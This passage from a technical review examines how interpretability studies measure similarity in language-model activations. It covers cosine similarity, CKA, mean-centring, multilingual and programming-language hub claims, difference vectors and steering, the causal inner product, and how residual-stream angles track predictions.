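In CodeLlama 7B, all three predictors together explained 72% of the variation in Python proximity when it was measured with cosine, but only 13% with CKA. The standardised slope for length ratio also changed from +0.86 to −0.37. This slope shows only how proximity changes with length ratio. Whether Python is unusually close to the other languages depends on its average proximity, which can be positive with either slope. The sign change therefore does not establish the reversal Mitra and Kumar infer, from "Python is a hub" to "Python is an outlier".

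Their account of CKA is also inconsistent. They first state that any invertible linear transformation leaves CKA unchanged, and that adding the shared mean is such a transformation. Both claims are wrong, because stretching some directions more than others can change CKA, and adding a constant vector is not a linear transformation. They later write that shifting all the vectors can change CKA. That is false for the usual, centred definition, but their formula leaves out the centring. If their calculation also left it out, the shared mean they wanted to remove would still affect the scores.

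The reported results differ between CKA and the RV coefficient, an older statistic for comparing two sets of vectors. On the same model and problems, all three predictors together explained 30% of the variation with RV and 13% with CKA. Linear CKA equals the RV coefficient when both use centred data, so the two calculations must have differed in how the data were prepared or which tokens were used.

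CKA also needs matching rows, and Mitra and Kumar matched only tokens that appear in both texts. For an English sentence and its French translation, these are mostly names, numbers, punctuation and words with the same spelling. This excludes pairs like "dog" and "chien", which a test of convergence should include. The remaining tokens start from identical embeddings, so some similarity is likely even without shared meaning.

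The near-perfect CKA scores for translations are therefore weak evidence of convergence. They required only three shared tokens per sentence pair, and CKA is very high in small samples. Two unrelated texts of ten tokens each would score about 0.98 if their activations had 500 effective directions. A shared beginning-of-sequence token with a massive activation could push the score even closer to 1. A useful control would be CKA between non-matching sentences that share the same number of tokens.

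### Languages with little training data

A language's activations can have a high cosine with English even when the model understands the language poorly. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, mean-pooled the activations for 997 sentences and their translations in seven languages. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the cosine with English was close to 0.9 for every language, including Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar and neighbouring areas. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, Gemma scored 35.4 from German into English but only 1.2 from Jinghpaw. The similar cosines for both languages probably reflect the shared mean of the activations more than the meaning of the sentences. Subtracting the average for non-matching sentences, as Wu and colleagues did, would help separate the two.

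Sakajo and colleagues instead compared the relations between tokens. For each sentence, they linked tokens with nearby activations into a tree, then counted the insertions and deletions needed to turn the English tree into the other language's tree. In both multilingual models, the trees for German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian were closer to the English trees than those for Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw were. They conclude that models organise unfamiliar languages differently.

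But their measure is also sensitive to the number of tokens. They divide the distance between two trees by the longer tree's length. Converting a 30-token tree into a 60-token tree takes at least 30 insertions, so the result is at least 0.5 regardless of structure. In the multilingual models, the three low-resource languages had more tokens per text than the other languages, so some of the gap may come from the tokenizer.

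The baseline similarity differs between languages too. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) measured the average cosine between random tokens from the same language, for 30 languages in nine models. Languages with less training data generally had higher averages. In the final layer, the rank correlation between the amount of training data and the average cosine was −0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, −0.58 for Qwen3 8B and −0.25 for Gemma 3 12B. Some early and middle layers of the Gemma models showed the opposite pattern, and Amharic, the only language in the sample with a non-Latin script, did not fit the trend.

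They interpret the higher averages as a failure to use the available space. Tokenization may also contribute, since splitting unfamiliar words into a few common fragments makes random tokens more alike. Training the models further with a penalty on high cosines reduced the averages but improved performance only slightly, and only in the larger models, so high similarity is unlikely to be the main reason for poor performance in these languages. Whatever the cause, subtracting the same baseline or mean vector for every language can leave more shared similarity in some languages than in others.

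### Is Python a hub for code?

The evidence about Python is conflicting. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven programming languages. According to *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026), it found C# the most closely aligned with the others and Python the least. But Diera and colleagues also cite a study in which, when models wrote in the wrong programming language, they tended to use Python.

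Diera and colleagues ran 7,735 competitive programming solutions in 11 programming languages through StarEncoder, CodeLlama 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Randomly paired solutions had average cosines between 0.74 and 0.98, depending on the model and layer, so they mean-centred the activations for all later comparisons. In the two decoder models, a programming language's similarity to English problem descriptions still correlated with code length, with rank correlations reaching absolute values of 0.88 in one model and 0.96 in the other. They therefore kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the largest difference in average length between languages from sixfold to 1.6-fold.

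With both controls, no language was consistently central. Python and Ruby were close to each other in all three models, and C and C++ were close in two. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English descriptions, while Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest away. Token overlap does not explain this order, since Java shared the most tokens with English. The comparison paired programs with random descriptions, so it measures how close two languages are overall, not whether a program matches its own description.

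A second experiment did test matching content. For each candidate hub, Diera and colleagues fitted rotations that mapped the other languages' activations onto the hub's activations for the same problems. They then mapped a query and 100 candidate solutions into the hub's space and ranked the candidates by cosine similarity to the query. The table gives each hub's average rank among the alternatives, where lower is better.

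| Candidate hub | From code to code | From English to code |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 4.36 | 4.84 |
| C++ | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| JavaScript | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Ruby | 4.55 | 2.43 |
| Python | 5.90 | 3.23 |
| Rust | 6.97 | 8.09 |

Python was one of the worst hubs between programming languages but the second best between English and code. Retrieval was still weak in absolute terms. The correct solution's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank) was at most 0.22 for code and 0.14 for English, compared with about 0.05 for random ordering. The experiment also imposes the hub from outside the model, so it cannot show that a model uses any of these languages as an intermediate step.

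### Central languages and clearer signals

A language can be closest to all the others just because the model represents it with less noise. Suppose translations into English, French and Chinese all contain the same meaning vector, and their activations have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with it. If the noise is independent across languages, the cosine between two languages is the product of their cosines with the meaning vector. That gives 0.72 for English and French, 0.63 for English and Chinese, and 0.56 for French and Chinese. English is closest to both other languages even though the model doesn't convert either of them into English.

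The same explanation may apply to the steering results. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should work equally well if the models use a universal representation. But a model trained mostly on English may give cleaner steering vectors for English sentences, even if all languages share the same concept directions.

The evidence for convergence is stronger than the evidence for the hub claim, because the similarity between translations exceeds a suitable baseline without mean pooling. Wu and colleagues also report that interventions based on the dominant language predictably change a model's output for other kinds of input, so models seem to use the shared representation. The evidence supports a bias toward English in models trained mostly on English, especially for nouns and verbs, but it does not establish that these models first translate their input into English.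 The controlled comparisons of code do not support treating Python as a general hub.

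## What do the differences between paired inputs show?

A sentence and its translation ideally differ only in language, so subtracting one activation from the other should remove the shared content and leave a vector for the change of language. The same applies to any two inputs that differ in a single property. Suppose their activations are

x = m + s + e and x′ = m + s + v + e′

where m is the mean vector, s is the content the inputs share, v is the effect of changing the property, and e and e′ are noise. The difference vector is then

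x′ − x = v + (e′ − e)

The mean vector cancels, so mean-centring the activations beforehand would change nothing.

If pairs with very different content have parallel difference vectors, the model represents the property the same way whatever else the input contains. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which studies contrasts between languages, expects the vectors to be only approximately parallel. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives the exact condition, which is that every pair's difference is a multiple of one fixed vector.

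A linear classifier can separate the two values of a property even when the difference vectors point in very different directions. Suppose changing the property moves one input's activation from (0, 0) to (1, 5) and another's from (0, 5) to (1, 0). The first coordinate separates the two values perfectly, but the difference vectors, (1, 5) and (1, −5), have a cosine similarity of −0.92.

### Similar activations with unrelated differences

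Four activations can point in almost the same direction even when the differences between pairs of them are at right angles. Suppose two sentences that differ in tense have the activations (100, 1, 0) and (100, −1, 0), and two that differ in the gender of a person have (100, 0, 1) and (100, 0, −1). All six cosines between these activations are above 0.999. The difference vectors are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), with a cosine of 0, so tense and gender vary along perpendicular directions, which is hard to see from the cosines between the activations themselves.

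Difference vectors are also noisier than activations, because each contains the noise of two inputs. Their average can still be accurate when individual pairs agree poorly. If the shared difference v has length 1 and the combined noise in each pair has length 3, the difference vectors of two independent pairs have an expected cosine of only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, but the average over 100 pairs has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + 9/100) = 0.96 with v.

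The baseline for difference vectors is simpler than for raw activations. The difference vectors of two random pairs have an expected cosine of 0, because swapping the members of one pair flips the sign of the cosine. However, pairs that share a member are not independent. If a, b and c are unrelated vectors of equal length, a − b and a − c have an expected cosine of 0.5. As with mean-centring, a few high-variance coordinates can still dominate the cosine.

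Difference vectors can also be parallel for trivial reasons. If every pair replaces "he" with "she", the difference at that token is identical for all pairs in the embedding layer, before the model has processed anything. Parallel differences for "king"/"queen" and "uncle"/"aunt" are better evidence of a gender direction, because the two pairs share no words.

### Steering with a difference of averages

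If a difference vector represents a property, adding it to the residual stream should make the model's output show more of that property. In 2023, Jorgensen and colleagues tested a difference vector that doesn't require matched pairs. They averaged activations over texts that show the desired behaviour and subtracted the average over a sample of general text. They added the result at one layer, at the last token position.

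Under the mean-plus-noise model, the average over the target texts is roughly αf + b, where f is the direction for the behaviour, α is its average strength and b is the mean vector. If b is five times as long as αf and perpendicular to it, f supplies only about 4% of the squared length of this uncentred average. A researcher who adds the average to an activation is then mostly adding b, which every activation already contains.

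In one experiment, GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments. A centred vector built from "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5 gave the least toxic and most positive continuations, outperforming both the same vector without centring and the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate". A vector built from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive. The toxicity classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that supplied the prompts and the non-toxic texts, so its scores may partly reflect how closely the continuations matched that collection's style.

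Centred vectors also changed the genre of stories, as measured by the frequency of words typical of each genre. That test compared them only with an unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much centring contributed.

Jorgensen and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of the benefit of centring, using GPT-J. They averaged activations over prompts containing examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to a prompt without examples. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

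Centring did not help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where it would. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that subtracting a contrasting prompt may already centre the vector implicitly. This fits the algebra, since the mean m cancels in (x′ − m) − (x − m) = x′ − x. Matched pairs also cancel the content they share, whereas a difference between fantasy stories and general web text includes whatever distinguishes stories in general from web text.

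### Does agreement predict the effect of steering?

When difference vectors agree across pairs, they show that the model writes a property into the stream consistently. The effect of steering along their shared direction depends on whether later blocks respond to it. For example, replacing a final full stop with a question mark may shift last-token activations very consistently, yet adding that shift to other activations might barely alter the answer. The average difference can also steer well even when the individual differences are noisy.

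The length of the added vector matters too, although cosine ignores it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) compares two common steering methods. Contrastive Activation Addition gives the vectors for different behaviours the same length but does not adjust for the stream's growth between layers. Activation Addition, the method behind the "Love" and "Hate" vector, leaves each difference at its original length. A steering coefficient of 3 therefore means something different in each method.

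Steering has a mixed record. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which steering vectors were often ineffective, changed unrelated properties or depended heavily on the chosen strength. To test directly whether agreement between difference vectors predicts successful steering, researchers could measure that agreement for many properties on one set of pairs, then steer separate prompts with vectors scaled to a fixed fraction of the activation's norm. Without such a test, parallel difference vectors are evidence about how a model represents a property, but only a reason to try steering.

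### Can rescaling make cosines arbitrary?

All these comparisons assume that the ordinary dot product is a sensible way to measure angles. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that this assumption can fail in a simple linear model. The model is a recommender system that gives every user and every item a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by 3 changes no prediction, but it can change the cosines between items.

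Take two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user with vector (3, 2). The items have a cosine of 0, and the user's scores for them are 5 and 1. If we triple the items' first coordinate and divide the user's by three, the items' vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user's becomes (1, 2). The scores are still 5 and 1, but the items' cosine is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Training leaves this freedom if it penalises large values only in the product of the two learned matrices, because every such rescaling is then an equally good solution. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one allowed rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. If training instead penalises each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique up to rotation, so its cosines are fixed. Steck and colleagues note that even these cosines may not be the best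 measure of meaning.

They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that three allowed rescalings of the same solution produced very different patterns of item similarity. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models.

### Does the problem carry over to transformers?

The normalisation layers in a transformer prevent the same rescaling of the residual stream, but they permit rotations. We can absorb RMSNorm's gain into the next layer's weights, and without the gain, Norm(Qx) = Q Norm(x) for any rotation Q. The next layer's weights can then undo Q.

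This fails for stretching. In two dimensions, Norm turns (1, 0) into (√2, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, √2). Tripling the first coordinate of the stream changes neither result, so any matrix that restores the original normalized vectors must leave both axes unchanged. But Norm leaves (1, 1) as it is and turns the stretched version, (3, 1), into about (1.34, 0.45). No fixed matrix can correct all three vectors, so stretching the stream would generally change the model's computation.

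The argument of Steck and colleagues therefore does not make cosines in the residual stream arbitrary, but it does apply to activations after the normalisation gain. Tripling one coordinate's gain and dividing by 3 all the weights that multiply that coordinate leaves every prediction unchanged, but changes the cosines between the vectors after the gain. This is a reason to compare raw activations, or normalised activations before the gain.

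Yao and colleagues point out that rescaling an attention head's keys can also change the cosines between them, while a compensating change to the queries preserves every attention score. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses the angles between keys to decide which ones to delete, so it could delete different tokens' keys in two versions of a model that compute exactly the same function. The rescaling doesn't change the residual stream, so it doesn't affect cosines there.

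A cosine that rescaling cannot change may still be due to chance in one training run. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should show that an angle is stable when the model is retrained before attributing it to anything beyond a particular set of weights.

The claim that a property has one direction depends less on the choice of measure than the claim that two properties have perpendicular directions. If two difference vectors are exactly parallel, they remain parallel after any stretching, rotation or shift of the activations. Stretching can change a right angle, however. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not.

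### The causal inner product

At the model's output, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, replace the ordinary dot product with one based on meaning. They write the probability of token y after text x as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here γ(y) is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix, and λ(x) is the vector this matrix multiplies, after the final normalisation. For any invertible matrix A and constant vector β, replacing γ with Aγ + β and λ with A⁻ᵀλ (λ multiplied by the inverse transpose of A) leaves the probabilities unchanged. This argument considers only the softmax, and the final normalisation rules out some of these changes, but its gain still allows individual coordinates to be stretched, so the problem remains.

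They choose a measure under which properties that can vary independently, which they call causally separable, have perpendicular directions. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English to both French and Russian at once.

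The resulting causal inner product of two token difference vectors u and v is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening the vocabulary. If we stretch the token vectors, the covariance changes in a way that exactly compensates. Suppose both coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. After we triple the first coordinate its variance is 9, and the product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, the same as before.

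The derivation assumes that enough mutually separable properties exist to span the whole space, and that some inner product makes them perpendicular. It also assumes that the values of separable properties are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, so knowing that a word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even with these assumptions, the theory leaves one free positive number per dimension. Park, Choe and Veitch set all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice.

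### What supports it?

They tested the approach on 27 properties in Llama 2 7B, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. For each word pair, they estimated the property's direction from the other pairs and projected the left-out pair's difference vector onto it. Matching pairs had much larger projections than 100,000 random word pairs for every property except the relation between a thing and its parts.

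The French-to-Spanish direction also distinguished whole French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction did not. To steer the model, Park, Choe and Veitch multiplied the token direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ and added the result to λ(x). When the prompt was "Long live the", adding a large enough male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and removed "king" from the top five. In their tests, male-to-female vectors changed the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but not that of "King" relative to "king".

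Their evidence that separable properties are perpendicular is weaker. Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, though related properties, such as verb forms, had larger inner products. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. That paper tests a later extension of the theory, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which represents categories such as "animal" as well as two-way contrasts.

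In Gemma 2B, the extension's method placed joy at right angles to sadness. One might expect opposites to point in opposite directions, though this is debatable because both words name emotions. A stronger reason for doubt is that categories of randomly chosen objects showed the same geometry, as did real categories with an untrained unembedding matrix. Gemma 2B has a width of 2,048 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.02. Near-perpendicular directions therefore need to be compared with those from random categories before they count as evidence about meaning.

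This criticism largely does not affect the steering results or the agreement between word pairs. The method is also limited to properties that pairs of single tokens can express, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. A pair can also be ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and card rank as well as in gender.

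### Measuring change by its effect on predictions

Park, Nief, Choe, Veitch and colleagues later argued that no single flat geometry fits the softmax. They measure the difference between two vectors by the KL divergence between the resulting predicted probabilities. By this measure, the same step in λ can change the predictions a great deal in one context and hardly at all in another.

Their method, dual steering, works with the average token vector under the model's prediction:

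φ(λ) = sum over y of P(y | λ) γ(y)

Ordinary steering adds a direction to λ, while dual steering changes λ so that φ(λ) moves along that direction. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "father" at (−1, 0), "mother" at (1, 0) and "friend" at (0, 1). We steer towards "mother" along (1, 0), from λ = (−2, 1) to λ = (2, 1).

| Token | Start | Halfway, ordinary steering | Halfway, dual steering | End |
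|---|---|---|---|---|
| "father" | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| "mother" | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| "friend" | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Halfway through ordinary steering, "friend" becomes the most likely word, although we only wanted to change the gender. Dual steering keeps the probability of "friend" fixed because that probability is the second coordinate of φ(λ). Park, Nief and colleagues found an effect similar to that of ordinary steering when they moved in a straight line between the vectors of two real contexts, whose next words were "Paris" and "Berlin". At the midpoint, both cities were less likely, and words that suited either context, such as "the", were more likely.

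To find each small step Δλ along a direction β, dual steering solves

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where ε is the step size and Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. The steering vector from the causal inner product has the same form, except that its covariance counts every token equally. Dual steering therefore changes direction as the prediction changes. When the model is nearly certain of a few tokens, the equation may have no stable solution, so the method adds a small constant to the covariance in every direction.

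Park, Nief and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches a chosen score on a linear probe with the least KL divergence from the original prediction. If the target property is also independent of everything else in the prediction, the method changes the rest as little as possible. The guarantee depends on the probe, since steering with a gender probe that also picks up occupation would change both.

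They compared the methods on Gemma 3 4B, steering properties such as verb tense and language (English to French), and on MetaCLIP 2, a model that matches images with text. Dual steering preserved unrelated parts of the prediction better on all three measures. Ordinary steering often did reasonably well when its direction was the average difference between λ vectors from contrasting prompts, but even then the ranking of unrelated tokens could shift considerably.

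They also question the earlier steering evidence. A constant ratio between the probabilities of "King" and "king" does not mean that the probabilities themselves are constant. Both could halve, from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.2, while an unrelated word becomes more likely.

Researchers sometimes use cosine to compare a difference vector with the weights of a probe, but a low cosine is weak evidence that the two represent different things. Suppose two groups of normally distributed activations have averages that differ by (1, 1), and each group has a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (0.01, 1), because the first axis is much noisier. The cosine between these weights and the difference vector is only about 0.71, although both come from the same property.

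The causal inner product and dual steering both apply to the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, where the effect of a change depends on the remaining blocks as well as the token vectors. Neither paper derives a measure for those layers, so whitening middle-layer activations with the vocabulary's covariance would need a separate justification.

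## How closely do angles follow what the model predicts?

Two activations can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and still lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the last activations of two inputs are x = (10, 1, 0) and y = (10, 0, 1), and the vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" with the unembedding vector (0, 30, 0) and "no" with (0, 0, 30). The dot product of x and y is 100 and both have a squared length of 101, so their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. The final normalisation divides both vectors by 5.8. The scores for x are 5.2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which makes "yes" 99.4% likely. For y, "no" is 99.4% likely. The large first coordinate dominates the cosine but has no effect on which token is more likely.

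Vectors with a low cosine can also give identical predictions. For example, (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) have a cosine of only 0.01, but they give the same predictions if the token vectors differ only in the first coordinate. The architecture therefore doesn't tie angles to predictions, so the strength of the link in trained models has to be measured.

### Endpoints and competitors

In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) measured how closely angles follow the model's predictions in Gemma 2B and 7B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They ran 1,024 web passages of 256 tokens through each model and recorded the last token's activation after every block. A passage's endpoint is its activation after the last block, before the readout. At each layer, they compared each passage's activation with its own endpoint and with the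 other 1,023 endpoints.

A competitor is another passage's endpoint that is closer to the activation than the activation's own endpoint. An activation unrelated to its endpoint would have about 512 competitors on average. The count is always zero after the last block, because the activation is then the endpoint itself.

Mudarisov and colleagues tested whether distances between endpoints reflect the model's predictions. For each passage, they ranked the possible next tokens by probability, then found other passages for which the token at each rank was the top prediction. In all six models, these passages' endpoints tended to be farther from the original passage's endpoint in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) when the token ranked lower. With Euclidean distance, the trend was significant in only four models.

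However, cosine distance tracks differences in predictions fairly loosely. The correlation between the cosine distance of two endpoints and the KL divergence of their predictions ranged from 0.25 in Mistral 7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, so a linear relation explains only 6% to 40% of the variation. The two measures cannot match perfectly, because KL divergence depends on the order of the two predictions and cosine distance does not. The measurements use raw activations, and mean-centring or standardising them might strengthen the correlation.

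### How a small turn removes most competitors

In all six models, an activation was on average closer to its own endpoint than to the average alternative from the first block onwards. Many individual alternatives were still closer. Mudarisov and colleagues explain this combination with a model in which all endpoints share a direction m:

yⱼ = R(ρm + √(1 − ρ²) vⱼ)

x = r(bm + √(1 − b²) w)

Here yⱼ is an endpoint, x is the current activation, and R and r are their lengths. The numbers ρ and b are their cosines with m, while vⱼ and w are unit vectors at right angles to m. The cosine between x and yⱼ is

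cos(x, yⱼ) = bρ + √((1 − b²)(1 − ρ²)) w·vⱼ

Only w·vⱼ differs between endpoints. If a is the value for the activation's own endpoint, another endpoint is a competitor exactly when its w·vⱼ is greater than a.

The model assumes that the vectors vⱼ of the other endpoints point in random directions in D dimensions. Their dot products with w then follow an approximately normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. For M alternatives,

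expected competitors ≈ M × (1 − Φ(a√D))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table uses D = 1,000 and M = 1,023. Its third column gives the cosine between the whole activation and its endpoint if the shared direction makes up 60% of the squared length of both.

| Alignment a | Angle between w and the endpoint's v | Cosine of the whole vectors | Expected competitors |
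|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.600 | 512 |
| 0.01 | 89.4° | 0.604 | 385 |
| 0.03 | 88.3° | 0.612 | 175 |
| 0.06 | 86.6° | 0.624 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 0.640 | 0.8 |

The alignments of the alternative endpoints average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.032. Any positive alignment for the activation's own endpoint is therefore higher than the average alternative, but it must be several standard deviations above 0 to exceed nearly all of them.

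The number of competitors can also fall suddenly while the activation turns steadily. An increase from 0.01 to 0.03 roughly halves the number, but an increase from 0.06 to 0.1 cuts it by a factor of 37. A sharp drop at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer does anything special. The raw cosine in the third column rises by only 0.036 as the number of competitors falls from 385 to less than 1.

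Real endpoints do not spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, an alignment of 0.1 would leave about 160 competitors, compared with 0.8 in 1,000 dimensions. To test how much the spread matters, Mudarisov and colleagues fitted several distributions to endpoints from one set of documents, then used each one to predict the share of competitors at every layer for passages from other documents.

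In Qwen2.5 7B, predictions based on random directions were typically wrong by a factor of 45. Predictions from a normal distribution with the fitted mean and covariance of the endpoint directions were wrong by a factor of 1.4, and this was the best of the fitted distributions in five of the six models. A competitor count therefore depends on both the activation and the spread of the endpoints, so two models can have equal counts but different alignment.

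### Flat distances and changing competitors

In the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, activations turned towards their endpoints while the Euclidean distance to them hardly changed. This is possible because distance also depends on length. Suppose that between two layers, an activation's cosine with its endpoint rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while its length grows from 0.2 to 0.8 times the endpoint's length. The distance between the activation and its endpoint equals the endpoint's length at both layers.

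Length probably also explains why five of the models kept hundreds of Euclidean competitors through much of their depth. For example, an activation of length 10 is about 197 away from its own endpoint if that endpoint has length 200 and the cosine between them is 0.3. It is only about 180 away from an unrelated endpoint of length 180 at right angles to it. When the residual stream is much shorter than the endpoints, the Euclidean competitors are mostly the shorter endpoints, regardless of what they predict, so cosine is the better measure for this comparison.

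The set of competitors also changes as it shrinks. With cosine distance, some endpoints became competitors at layers where the average count was falling, most persistently in Qwen2.5 1.5B. To see how this can happen, let u be the direction of an activation's own endpoint and uⱼ the direction of another, both scaled to length 1. The other endpoint is a competitor when

g(x) = x·(u − uⱼ)

is negative. An update δ changes g by δ·(u − uⱼ), which can be positive for one alternative and negative for another. The same update can therefore remove some competitors and add others.

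An activation that moved in a straight line to its endpoint could never gain a competitor. Because g is linear in x, the value of g at any later point on the line is a weighted average of its current value and its value at the endpoint. The endpoint value cannot be negative, since no direction is closer to u than u itself, so once g is zero or positive, it stays that way. The same proof works for Euclidean distance.

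Each new competitor therefore shows that the activation took a bent path or turned back, unless it came from rounding errors, which can create a new competitor when two endpoints are almost equally close. A bent path is unsurprising, because dozens of blocks are unlikely to write exactly along one line. Mudarisov and colleagues acknowledge that changing competitors do not show that the model searches through a list of candidates.

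When the set of competitors shrinks, those that remain can also be less similar to each other on average. Suppose an activation in two dimensions points at 60°, its own endpoint is at 0°, and three other endpoints are at 30°, 90° and 105°, all of the same length. All three are competitors, and the angles between them average 50°. If the activation moves a fifth of the way towards its endpoint in a straight line, it points at about 49°. The endpoint at 105° is then no longer a competitor, and the remaining two are 60° apart.

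### What explains the early preference?

The last token accounts for much of an activation's early preference for its own endpoint. Mudarisov and colleagues tested this with 2,000 further passages per model, 40 for each of 50 common final tokens. They compared each activation with the endpoints of 39 other passages ending in the same token and 39 ending in other tokens. After the first block of Qwen2.5 1.5B, 36.4% of the same-token endpoints were competitors, compared with 5.8% of the others. In Gemma 7B, the figures were 25.3% and 5.9%. The average preference for the own endpoint remained in all six models, so context also seems to contribute.

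They also removed the direction of the last token's embedding from each activation and its endpoint. With cosine distance, the preference was still present after the first block in every model. This control is weaker because later blocks and other directions can also carry the token's identity.

Their control for the document does not rule out an effect of its topic. Excluding alternatives from the same document changed the cosine results very little, but it removed only about 6 of the 1,023 alternatives for any given passage. An activation and its own endpoint always come from the same document, so a stricter test would draw the alternatives from that document too, just as the token test used alternatives with the same final token.

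The larger problem is that an endpoint is the sum of the current activation and all later updates. If the activation is a tenth as long as its endpoint and at right angles to the later updates, the cosine between the activation and the endpoint is exactly 0.1. Without a shared direction, a cosine of 0.1 would leave fewer than one competitor in the 1,000-dimensional model, even if the later updates alone determined the prediction. Mudarisov and colleagues mention information carried along the residual stream as a possible contributor to the early preference. Comparing each activation with only the sum of the later updates would remove this built-in similarity. Until someone does that, the early preference is weak evidence that a model's prediction has begun to settle.

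### The prediction direction

A more direct approach measures activations relative to the token the model outputs. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, calls that token's unembedding vector the prediction direction. The study covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the angle between the prediction direction and the main directions of variation across prompts averaged 84° to 87°, depending on the set of prompts. At the last layer it fell to between 73° and 82°.

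This helps explain why cosine similarity is only loosely related to predictions. The mean vector and the high-variance directions largely determine the cosine of two raw activations. If the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to these, the predicted token can change while the cosine stays almost the same.

Guda suggests that models turn most of their variation away from the readout so that it doesn't interfere with the prediction. The angles are weak evidence for this, because random directions would give similar angles. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically lies about 89° from any single axis and about 85° from the space spanned by 30 axes. The smaller angles at the last layer are more informative, because they suggest that more of the variation there concerns the next token.

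Guda also removed the prediction direction and up to 28 of the most variable remaining directions, then compared what was left. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set, prompts from the same group had lower cosines with each other than with prompts from other groups. Guda interprets this as prompt-specific information that compensates for differences closer to the readout.

A simpler explanation comes from the centring identity. If the removed directions contain all the differences between the group averages, the remaining deviations within each group add up to zero. The cosine between two deviations then averages about −1/(n − 1) within a group of n prompts and 0 across groups. The three exceptions all came from a prompt set with 14 groups, whose averages differ in at most 13 directions, so the method could have removed most of these differences. That set had 16 prompts per group,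 so the expected average cosine within a group is only −0.07, compared with −0.14 and −0.33 for the other two sets.

### Three phases of prediction

In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) removed the last word from 330 English idioms, gave them to GPT-2 XL, and applied the logit lens after every layer. The median loss on the correct word fell at almost every layer, which supports the idea that blocks refine a prediction step by step. They also conclude that the speed of convergence reflects the model's uncertainty. But the score that best separated right from wrong completions, with an AUROC of 0.92, uses only the final probability of the chosen token, so it isn't evidence about how the prediction changes across layers.

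The plain logit lens can miss information that the readout does not yet respond to. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, therefore trained a correction for each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

h̃ = (I + A)h + b

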